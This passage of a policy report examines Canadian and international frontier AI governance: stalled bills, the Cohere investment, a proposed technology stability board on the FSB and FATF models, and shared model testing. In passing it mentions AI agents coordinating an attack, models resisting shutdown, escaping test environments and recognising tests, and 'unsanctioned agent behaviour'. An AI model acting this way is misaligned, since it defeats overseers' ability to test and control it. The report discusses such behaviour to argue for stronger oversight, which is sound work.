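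Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. The rest were guidance, strategies or bills that had not passed. Six of the 136 provisions on testing were binding. The paper's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its detailed results list Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework law as binding and as reaching the company that built the model. The EU is the only jurisdiction that imposes a binding duty on model developers to report incidents.

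Canada has provisions on risk assessment, testing and prohibitions, but those on risk assessment and testing are not binding, and there is no duty to report serious incidents. Its one relevant legal definition covers generative AI, which it identifies by the content a system produces, not by how capable the system is. Canada's evaluation body, CAISI, has no enforcement powers, but of the eleven jurisdictions with such a body, only the EU lets it act on what it finds.

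The study's categories come partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU score well. The study also records only what the texts require, which can differ from what companies do. A Japanese expert consulted for the study said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

These results fit Leicht's view that middle powers cannot steer frontier developers, but they don't prove it, because hardly any middle powers have passed a law that would test it. South Korea is the case for Canada to watch because it is the only country in the study that wrote binding duties for general-purpose AI companies on its own initiative. Its enforcement decree dates from 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well the duties work.

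### From the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act to the current bills

Canada nearly had a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The government introduced it in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, alongside a new privacy law and a tribunal to hear privacy appeals. AIDA was the country's first attempt to regulate both high-impact and general-purpose AI systems, according to Gowling WLG's *Federal Privacy Reform* (2025).

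The House industry committee did not begin studying the bill until September 2023. By November 2024 it had held 31 meetings and heard 69 witnesses, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-27*, but still had a long list of amendments to consider. The parties could not agree on AIDA or on whether the tribunal would weaken the privacy commissioner. MPs discussed splitting the bill so each half could move separately, but never agreed to do it. The entire bill died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025.

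That left the 2023 voluntary code, which the government had meant as a stopgap until AIDA took effect. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it. The expert also said that Ottawa was prioritising the commercialisation of AI and so was unlikely to try another general AI law.

Bill C-36, the privacy legislation that Solomon pointed to after Coxon's resignation, would require organizations to explain significant automated decisions about people and would allow fines of up to $25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue. It contains nothing like AIDA, as Mondaq's *Ottawa Tables Long-awaited Federal Privacy Reform Legislation* points out. The bill was still at second reading in the House of Commons on 16 November 2026, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-36 And The Workplace* (2026). Even if it passes,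 Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) expects it to take effect only around 2030, which is later than the shortest timeline to AGI in the AIGS Canada white paper.

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is further along and does place duties on AI companies. It is best known for barring children under 16 from social media, but it also covers chatbots. A company would have to reduce the risk of its chatbot producing harmful content, posing as a human or encouraging violence. If a user expressed intent to commit suicide or hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human help, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. The bill sets no minimum age for chatbots. Culture minister Marc Miller said this is because they also have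 a role in schools and in the government's AI strategy, according to CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026).

As of 5 December 2026, the House heritage committee had one day of testimony left and planned to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill must then pass the House, where the Liberals have a majority, and the Senate. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Michael Geist (2026) criticised the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations, including how many users a service needs before the law applies.

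The maximum fine under C-34 is 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, so the small size of the Canadian market does not limit the penalty. But the fine penalizes only companies that stay in Canada and disobey, so it does not discourage a company from leaving.

The definition of a chatbot service is a more basic limit for anyone worried about superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance*, it covers systems that the public can reach through a website or app and that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The law would not cover a model that a developer used only in its own laboratory, such as to help build the next model.

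### The Tumbler Ridge shooting and voluntary standards

Canadians arguing against voluntary standards most often cite the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier but had not alerted the police. No law specified when it should do so, and the company applied its own threshold.

Miller referred to the shooting when he defended C-34 before the heritage committee. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, raised it in November, after Canada signed a French-led voluntary declaration on AI safety. Martin-Bariteau told Global News that anyone who wanted to know how well the industry's voluntary standards work should "go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge", and argued that voluntary agreements will never work without regulators to follow up. An editorial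 in The Equity, a local newspaper, had made the same complaint about AI for All in June, saying that the strategy depends largely on the companies' good will.

One terrible case cannot show how often voluntary standards fail, and a legal duty might not have changed the outcome. A strict threshold could still have missed this user, while a loose one would send the police many private conversations from people who pose no danger. C-34 takes a cautious route. According to the Government of Canada (2026), it would require chatbot companies to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis. The public and the regulator could then criticise a bad threshold before someone dies.

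The shooting involved one person's misuse of a chatbot, which is very different from losing control of a superintelligence, but any frontier developer might face a decision like OpenAI's. If a company's own tests showed a model resisting shutdown, the Canadian government would not know, and Canada has no reporting duty that would require the company to tell it.

### What a minimal frontier law could require

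The EU and California already have laws for the most capable models, and a Canadian law could borrow from both. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it by trying to make it misbehave, but may do this in-house. The developer must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which can impose fines.

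California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A comparison of the two laws by Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, found no duty to report near misses and no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. Both omissions matter for loss of control, because a near miss may be the only warning.

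A minimal Canadian law could apply above California's threshold and require developers to file in Ottawa the safety plans and test results they already prepare for the EU or California. It would also require them to report serious incidents and near misses directly to a Canadian authority. According to Schwab and colleagues, an enforceable reporting duty needs a named body to report to, a defined trigger, a deadline and a penalty. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches would be a reasonable model. CAISI could receive the reports, but Parliament would have to give it legal powers first.

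Few developers would leave Canada over the law, because they already do most of the work it requires. The US government might retaliate anyway, but it would struggle to call the law an attack on American companies when California imposes much the same duties on them. The law would also keep information coming to the Canadian government if the US government ever overrode California's law.

The benefit is correspondingly modest. Canada would learn about dangerous incidents sooner and could warn others, but no developer would have to slow down. Parliament could go further and ban the sale of any model that had not passed an independent evaluation. Companies might then submit their models for testing, or release them later in Canada. Neither measure would stop a company from training a dangerous model abroad and never selling it in Canada.

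Government contracts offer a smaller lever that needs no new law. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to pass checks before a system goes into use and after a major model update. Bruce Tong proposes in Policy Options that Canada attach conditions to contracts for critical services such as hospitals and tax collection. Suppliers would have to allow audits, and part of the contract's value would go into a reserve to pay for switching to another vendor. Tong would apply the conditions to suppliers of every nationality so that the United States could not easily treat them as another digital tax.

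Tong wants the contracts to keep services running if a vendor withdraws, but the government could also use them to request safety test results. AI for All promises a Canada Trusted AI Certification program, which could provide a standard for the contracts. Many frontier developers want government customers, but they probably wouldn't redesign a model to win the Canadian government's business.

### The Cohere investment

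Ottawa's largest intervention in a model developer is its planned purchase of a stake in Cohere. On 29 October 2026, Carney announced a federal investment of up to $1.6 billion. The money is part of a funding round of up to $7 billion that values the company at nearly $36 billion, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. Germany's Schwarz Group is leading the round, and the American chipmaker Nvidia is also taking part. The Government of Canada (2025) had earlier committed up to $240 million to a Cohere data-centre project.

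The Canada Development Investment Corporation, a Crown corporation, is making the investment in stages tied to milestones. Solomon said that "jobs and revenue targets are key" but would not disclose the terms. Cohere has promised at least 1,000 technical jobs and $1.7 billion for computing infrastructure by 2030, and it will keep its headquarters in Canada.

The deal's only public commitment on safety is a promise to continue working with CAISI. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* lists it alongside research partnerships and opportunities for students. The commitment isn't new, because Cohere had already agreed to work with CAISI on AI's practical risks and on security safeguards, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. The undisclosed terms may include more safety commitments, but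 the government has not claimed that they do.

Solomon says the deal gives Canada "a seat at the table to control and build this technology", as quoted in BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake*. Any control would extend only to Cohere. At the announced valuation, $1.6 billion would buy about 4.5 per cent of the company, and outsiders cannot tell whether the shares come with a board seat or a veto. Conservative MP David Bexte attacked the deal's secrecy in the House of Commons. Jim Balsillie, who once co-led the phone maker Research in Motion, argued that the deal undermines the case for strategic public investment, according to BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the "poster child" for government investment*.

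Owning part of Cohere might give Canada a fallback, though it gives Canada no vote at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A government that can move its hospitals and ministries to a Canadian model is less exposed when Washington restricts an American one, and can bargain a little harder. Sean Mullin of Toronto's Munk School made a version of this argument in HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*, while conceding that Cohere will not replace the US giants. The fallback is useful for routine work with sensitive data, but much less useful for tasks that only the best models can do, such as defending against an attacker who has one.

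The money may add to the race. Cohere (2026) said in its announcement of the funding round it would spend part of the money on infrastructure to train "frontier-level enterprise models".

However, Schwab and colleagues place Cohere's models below California's threshold for a frontier model, based on estimated training compute. The whole $7 billion round is roughly a hundredth of the US$500 billion that a shared middle-power frontier model might cost. Investment on the scale of this round is unlikely to make American or Chinese developers move faster.

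The investment is more likely to affect Ottawa's own judgement. The government now profits if Cohere grows, and it has made revenue a condition of further payments, so a costly safety rule that covered Cohere would reduce the value of a public asset. A law that used California's threshold would avoid this conflict of interest for now, because Cohere's models fall below it. If Cohere reaches the frontier, the conflict will arise just as its models become dangerous enough to need the rule.

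Paying in stages gives Ottawa a chance to deal with this early. If the contract allows new conditions, the government could require Cohere to let CAISI test each major model before release and to publish the results. CAISI would gain practice with a company that has reason to cooperate. The requirement would not bind foreign developers, but Canada could then ask larger developers to accept a test that a Canadian company had already passed.

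## A global technology stability board

Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed an international body on AI safety, a "technology stability board", in September 2026. He took the idea from finance, where he chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB) from 2011 to 2018. The basic case for such a body is that OpenAI and Google could refuse to let CAISI test their models, even if Cohere agreed, but would find it harder to refuse two dozen governments asking together.

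### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) at its London summit in April 2009, seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. An older forum had done similar work since 1999 for the G7 and a few financial centres, but China, India and Brazil had no seats on it. The FSB brings together national financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions. It consults about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups and has its secretariat in Basel, according to the FSB's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026).

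The FSB cannot pass a law or fine a bank. Its charter creates no legal obligations, and its members decide by consensus. Its influence comes from a routine that they repeat for each new problem:

1. Officials from the member countries look for weaknesses in the financial system and report them to the G20.
2. The FSB, or a specialist group such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, writes a standard to correct the weakness.
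3. The G20's leaders endorse the standard, which makes it embarrassing for their own regulators to ignore.
4. Each country's regulator turns the standard into binding domestic rules.
5. Officials from other member countries review whether the regulator did so, and the FSB publishes what they find.

### From Lehman Brothers to a rule on bank capital

The FSB's best-known work concerns banks that are "too big to fail". In 2008 governments rescued several large banks because they feared that one bank's collapse would bring down others. Investors came to expect such rescues, so they lent to the biggest banks at lower interest rates, and those banks could take more risk at the public's expense.

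The Basel Committee identified these banks by scoring each one on five equally weighted measures: size, links to other institutions, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity, and business across borders. A bank with a high score must have more capital, the shareholders' money that takes the first losses. The extra amount starts at 1 per cent of the bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments with the riskier ones counted more heavily. At 1 per cent, a bank with $600 billion of these assets needs another $6 billion of capital.

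The FSB published its first list of 29 such banks in November 2011, the month Carney became chair. The list was not binding until national regulators acted on it. The US Federal Reserve adopted the surcharge in 2015 and made it stricter than the standard required. Canada had no bank on the first list, but its regulator imposed a 1 per cent surcharge on the country's six largest banks. Under Carney, the FSB also agreed that the listed banks should issue long-term debt whose holders would take losses if the bank failed, so that taxpayers would not have to.

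The system has limits. American regulators missed the January 2023 deadline for the last part of the Basel III capital rules, and nobody could penalize them. Two months later Credit Suisse, a bank on the FSB's list that met its capital requirements, lost its customers' confidence, and the Swiss government had to arrange an emergency takeover. An FSB peer review then recommended that Switzerland strengthen its bank supervisor. Such advice is useful after a bank failure but would be much less useful after a loss of control over a superintelligence.

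### What is missing for AI

Officials built the FSB just after a financial crisis that no government denied, but governments don't agree that AI poses a comparable danger. Those that think it does can point to the OpenAI breakout of spring 2026. According to Robert Trager (2026), who studies AI governance at Oxford, about 1,200 of the company's AI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. US President Donald Trump still calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

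Most countries also lack a regulator that could put a standard into force. A former G20 negotiator argues in IPS Journal that the Basel Committee works because its officials have roughly the same mandate at home. Only a few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. Canada, for example, has an AI minister and a testing institute, but neither can order a developer to do anything. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, wrote to G20 finance officials in August that many jurisdictions have no protocols for developing and releasing frontier models (Teodoreanu, 2026, *Guvernatorul Băncii Angliei explică modul*).

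Risk would also be harder to measure than in banking. Regulators can compare two banks by their capital, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Governments often use training compute as a substitute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that this is because developers often learn what a system can do only after training it. Compute helps regulators decide which models to examine, but it doesn't show whether those models are safe. To judge safety, a board would need common tests and a common pass mark. Some models can already recognise when they are being tested, which could make the results less reliable.

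Access is another obstacle, because AI testers mostly depend on the developer's permission, whereas a bank supervisor can demand to see a bank's books. Bailey has asked for more international testing and for access to the newest American models, according to Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială*. China would also object to deep access. Chatham House argues that Beijing cannot accept verification that lets outsiders see confidential training processes or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

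The most serious gap is membership. Nearly all of the 29 banks were based in countries with a seat at the FSB, so the officials who agreed on the surcharge could also impose it on most of those banks. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, and neither country has agreed to join a technology stability board.

Even with all of this in place, a board that worked at the FSB's pace would be a problem. The bank surcharge took full effect in January 2019, more than ten years after Lehman failed, while AIGS Canada warned in a 2025 white paper that AGI could arrive in one to three years. Carney could copy the FSB's peer reviews soonest, because they need only published laws and officials willing to read them.

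### Negotiations from September to December 2026

At the Evian summit in June, Carney compared an OpenAI proposal to the Financial Stability Board (FSB). In mid-September he told Bloomberg that governments needed to coordinate and that a board modelled on the FSB would "ultimately" make sense. Two days later, with Carney in the audience, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen offered to work with Canada, Britain and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning. CityNews reported that AI minister Evan Solomon, asked whether Canada would lead, said these were not conversations "one country is trying to take credit for".

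Solomon raised AI safety with G20 ministers on 18 September and the board with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, he said the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do.

This is a different body from the one Carney described, because the FSB does not examine banks itself. A board that tested models would need its own experts, secure computers and access to unreleased systems. A board like the FSB could manage with a small staff, but only if its members had capable regulators at home. Ottawa has not publicly chosen between the two, and it will have to choose before it can ask anyone to join.

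Other leaders were also working on AI oversight at the time. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that Carney took ten minutes to reply to his message that Canada would join, according to Reporter.gr, which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, then published a two-page call for global oversight of AI. On 22 September, Canada and 19 other countries issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly.

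The statement asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists Germany, South Africa and Turkey among the signatories. By late October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call. The statement is the firmest text Carney has signed on the subject, though it commits him only to exploring such an institution.

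Carney raised the subject with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 17 November, before a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Canadian government's summary, the two leaders agreed to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) pointed out that the summary included no timetable or responsible body.

The Chinese account gives even less detail. Global Times' *Xi says improvement, development of China-Canada relations right choice* (2026) mentions AI only between agricultural products and tourism in a list of fields where Carney wanted more cooperation. Neither account says that Xi supported the board.

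Carney told reporters the next day that the absence of any global governance of AI was an "enormous risk". He said he had shared with Xi his views on developing a framework. He wanted countries, "at a minimum", to develop ways of monitoring AI and to share lessons from incidents, NDTV reported. That is a much smaller request than testing every model before release, and China could agree to it without showing anyone its models' weights.

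On 3 December, days after an AI-enabled attack on federal computer systems, Solomon said that the board had become more urgent and that "we need to set something up very quickly". When reporters asked whether governments had confirmed the board or whether it was still theoretical, he didn't answer directly, according to Global News (2026), and said only that Canada was working with its allies.

After three months, governments have agreed to explore creating an institution, and Canada and China have agreed in general terms to cooperate more closely. Ottawa has not announced founding members, a mandate, a budget, a location or a start date. It also has not said whether developers would have to submit their models, or what would happen to a country that ignored the board's standards.

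### Washington's refusal

The US government had rejected the idea before Carney proposed it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September, the day of the joint statement, that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. On 14 September he had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance (Lagardien, 2026, *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI*).

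Kratsios made a more serious argument to the UN Security Council, that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand. This is a fair objection to detailed rules, since there is little agreement on how to measure the danger. But governments would understand AI better if they tested models together and compared incidents, which is the minimum Carney is asking for. The US government has not invested much in studying AI on its own, either. Its testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about US$10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what Britain's equivalent receives, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

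A stronger reason for the refusal is that the United States would gain little from a board. It can already regulate its own companies, as it did in June when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and a board would give other countries a say in how it does so. Any benefit would have to come from restraining China, which would need to accept the same rules.

Despite its general refusal, the United States joined the other G7 countries at Evian in agreeing to share data and impartial evaluations, and it is reportedly working with China on an emergency mechanism for AI. Carney might therefore have more success with a modest agreement on testing methods than with anything described as "global governance".

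### Hassabis's plan for a US-led body

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July. The paper proposes starting with a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American brokers under government supervision. The AI industry would pay most of the body's costs, and its board would include independent technical experts.

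Developers would at first submit their frontier models to the body for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, any frontier model, American or foreign, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattack, biological threats and signs of deception, and the body would update them perhaps every quarter. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis hoped that other countries would later build shared international standards on this base.

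The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed rival plans. Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a dangerous model from its first day, as the US aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Sam Altman wanted a US-led international forum comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* objected that company heads were designing a governance system "with no treaty, no charter, and no vote".

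For a while Hassabis's version looked likely to succeed. He told Axios that his talks with the Trump administration were going well and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after his essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The plan then stalled. Reporter.gr wrote that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk had all told Trump they opposed it.

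An American body with this power would probably protect Canadians better than a Canadian-led board without it, since developers would usually sell Canadians the same model that had passed the American tests. But Canada would have no vote on the tests, and the companies being tested would fund the body and, at first, advise it on what to test. The tests would also come just before release, when a developer may already have used the model internally for months. Anyone who fears that AI will escape while helping to build its successor would want tests much earlier.

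### What a board could do without the United States

Many analysts doubt that a standards body could have much effect without American and Chinese support, according to Reporter.gr. The countries that most want such a body buy frontier AI, so they cannot order a developer to do anything before its product reaches them.

Members could still agree among themselves on what counts as a serious incident, share the cost of testers, and review one another's laws. The reviews might matter most at first, since they would push governments to create the AI regulators that nearly all of them lack. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a more ambitious plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in which middle powers would open their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. The plan depends on the EU and large economies such as India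 and Japan taking part, because Canada's own market would add little.

The companies might cooperate even if the US government did not. Altman and Amodei both told the Security Council in September that they wanted a global organization to set AI standards, and both have promised outside evaluators deep access to their systems. A board could ask them to promise its own testers the same access. But the US government could block this with another export order like June's, which would shut out all foreign nationals, including Canadian and Norwegian testers.

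A group that hosts talks can also gain some influence over what larger countries agree to. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge gives the example of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which has more influence on AI governance than its technology would suggest because American, Chinese and Indian initiatives can meet there. A board could do the same if both the United States and China wanted to take part. But China has already founded a rival, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 38 countries, and the US State Department is reportedly preparing to press partners to choose a side, according to Prothom Alo's *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন*. If China joined Carney's board and the United States stayed out, Washington would probably treat the board as part of the Chinese camp, and Canada would be the member most exposed to retaliation.

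Supporters can hope that the United States will join later, perhaps under another president. The FSB is a weak precedent for this, since the United States was a founding member and had taken part in the forum that preceded it. The G20 would be a natural place for Carney to launch a board in 2027, when Britain plans to make AI central to its presidency, but the United States is a member and could block a consensus.

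### Trager's proposal for a standards body

Trager published a plan in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December to give such a body some force. He thinks the United States and China are very unlikely to sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI now. He proposes an organization that would judge governments and leave companies to their own regulators. It would need no international inspectors, and he believes countries could set it up within months.

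His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty. The FATF checks whether each country's laws and regulators are good enough and puts countries that fail on a grey list or a black list. Banks must take extra care with blacklisted countries, and many stop doing business there. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

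An AI version would first agree on what national law should require. Trager suggests bans on models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, along with mandatory third-party safety evaluations. Countries would also have to ensure that AI improves itself only under strict supervision, and that people can stop the process. The body would certify countries that meet these standards, and its members would trade AI technology only with them.

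Trager responds to the problem of speed by pointing out that the FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. On access, he notes that laws are public, so the body wouldn't need to visit developers in California to learn whether the US government requires them to report incidents. Because a law doesn't prove that companies obey it, the body would also collect data from compute suppliers, and developers would agree to share information directly.

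Carney's proposal does not yet include a trade penalty. Members could refuse to buy AI services from badly regulated countries and withhold what those countries need to build more. The Netherlands could hold back its chipmaking machines, Germany its optical equipment and South Korea its memory chips. The threat is technically credible because, as Belfield notes, many steps of the AI supply chain are each controlled by one to three companies, while the goods needed for nuclear weapons have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Under his own 2024 plan, an international agency would certify national rules, and countries without a certificate would likewise lose the right to import advanced chips.

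These countries might not use that power against the United States. The FATF's lists hurt the countries on them because, as Trager explains, a bank that mishandles a risky client can lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars. That pressure comes from the American financial system, and Washington supported the FATF from the start. In AI, the United States would be the country that most needs to change its rules. The Netherlands and South Korea rely on it for defence, and both would lose one of their best customers.

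Trager expects the United States and China to join anyway, especially if their trading partners do. This is more plausible for China, which says it wants international rules and already has trouble buying advanced chips. It might become plausible for the United States too if American developers, who have asked for global standards, began to lose foreign sales because their government had not adopted any.

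Canada could help found such a board, since creating one would take only a declaration at a summit. But Canada does not require developers to have their models evaluated or to report serious incidents, so unless Parliament passed a frontier AI law first, Canada could fail the first review by a board it had proposed.

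## Shared testing, incident warnings and voluntary declarations

Governments can test AI models together without a new board or a treaty. Canada already belongs to a network of public institutes that do this, and in November 2026 it signed a declaration meant to extend their work. All of this work depends on developers agreeing to take part.

### How cooperation without a treaty is meant to work

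A developer gives a public institute such as CAISI access to a model, preferably before release. The institute's staff try to make the model do dangerous things, such as break into a computer network or help design a pathogen. They tell the developer what they found so that it can fix the worst faults, and they share their results with institutes in other countries.

Those results are useful abroad only if everyone records them in the same way. Suppose Canadian testers find that a model completes a simulated cyberattack in 10 per cent of attempts, while Japanese testers get 40 per cent. The Japanese team may have given the model more time or better software tools. A common format would list these conditions beside each score so that another institute could repeat the test.

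Incident warnings cover faults that testers miss. If a developer discovered that a model had escaped its test environment, it would tell its government, which would alert other governments so that their institutes could look for the same behaviour in other companies' models.

Participation is voluntary at first, but supporters expect repeated use to gradually make these practices hard to avoid. Once most developers submit to the same tests, a hospital or an insurer can ask why one company has not, and a parliament that wants to make testing compulsory has a proven method to write into law.

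### The international testing network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Canada, nine other countries and the European Union agreed to link their AI safety institutes. Canada's institute opened six months later. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates it. The founders included the United States but not China.

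In July 2025 the network's members, including Canada, held a joint exercise on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. It focused on leaks of sensitive information and on cybersecurity. The exercise was mainly about how to test agents properly, which is harder than grading a chatbot's answers because an agent can reach the same result by many routes.

Shared testing is an inexpensive way for Canada to learn about frontier models. CAISI's budget is too small to examine every model, but it can do part of the work in a shared programme and use the other participants' findings. It can also help write the testing methods, which may stay in use longer than any particular model.

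Membership does not entitle an institute to see a company's unreleased models, though. The US Commerce Department has told its institute to guard against foreign rules that it considers an unnecessary burden on American technology. American officials could see a common testing method as help for American companies, which would face one test instead of ten, or as the first step toward such a rule.

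### Britain's lost access to Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, which it promoted as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, and gave access only to vetted American organizations. Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had recently published findings on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by the previous version, so its staff knew what they wanted to check in the new one.

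The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had access to the model at its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. That includes CAISI.

Nobody has confirmed the reason. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Anthropic declined to comment on the decision, but a week earlier it had said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

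The suspicion became more plausible three weeks later. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had finished their tests. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Ten days before the launches, Anthropic had promised outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, but that promise does little for foreign testers if the company's own government can make them wait.

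If Americans must test a model first, foreign testers can still test it before launch, provided the Americans finish early enough. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its release that same month. The US institute could also share what it learns, but AISI did not say whether it had received the American results for Mythos 5.1, according to Reporter.gr.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has proposed a British law requiring any company that deploys a model in Britain to submit it for testing there. The law would help with ordinary commercial models, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers.

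Canada is in a weaker position than Britain, whose institute is one of the world's leading testers of frontier models but had no remedy when a developer refused. CAISI can still test models that are already on sale or whose weights are public. It would find faults only after release, but it would not need an invitation from the developer.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The joint statement that Canada and 19 other countries issued at the UN in September is the same document as the Finnish–Norwegian proposal, which Stubb and Støre launched on 21 September. The full text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 original signatories, including Mark Carney. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

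Besides raising the idea of an international institution, the Call asks companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can obtain trusted evaluations. If companies had already been giving evaluators that access, foreign evaluators might have seen Mythos 5.1. But the signatories did not promise to make testing mandatory, and only governments can do that, because a company can drop any test it imposes on itself.

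Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported. The text is much more modest. It creates no agency and sets no thresholds for intervention, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and it contains no request to slow down.

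The Call's supporters include Germany, Spain, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it. It launched without the United States, China, Britain or France, the permanent members of the Security Council whose support a new UN institution would need most.

Stubb tried to accommodate the United States. He said he would prefer a body within the UN, but that governments should keep their options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. Støre hoped the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the idea because both are more focused than the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

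Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the plan is a distraction. He believes governments are losing control of the companies, not the technology, and that the companies would carry on during the years it took to negotiate a worldwide agreement. He told the news agency AWP that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. He argued that the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end the companies' recklessness (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

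He has a good case against the EU and the United States, which both have laws to enforce, and the United States also has the companies within its jurisdiction. Canada has no frontier AI law and would struggle to prosecute an executive in California. It could pass such a law while it negotiates.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

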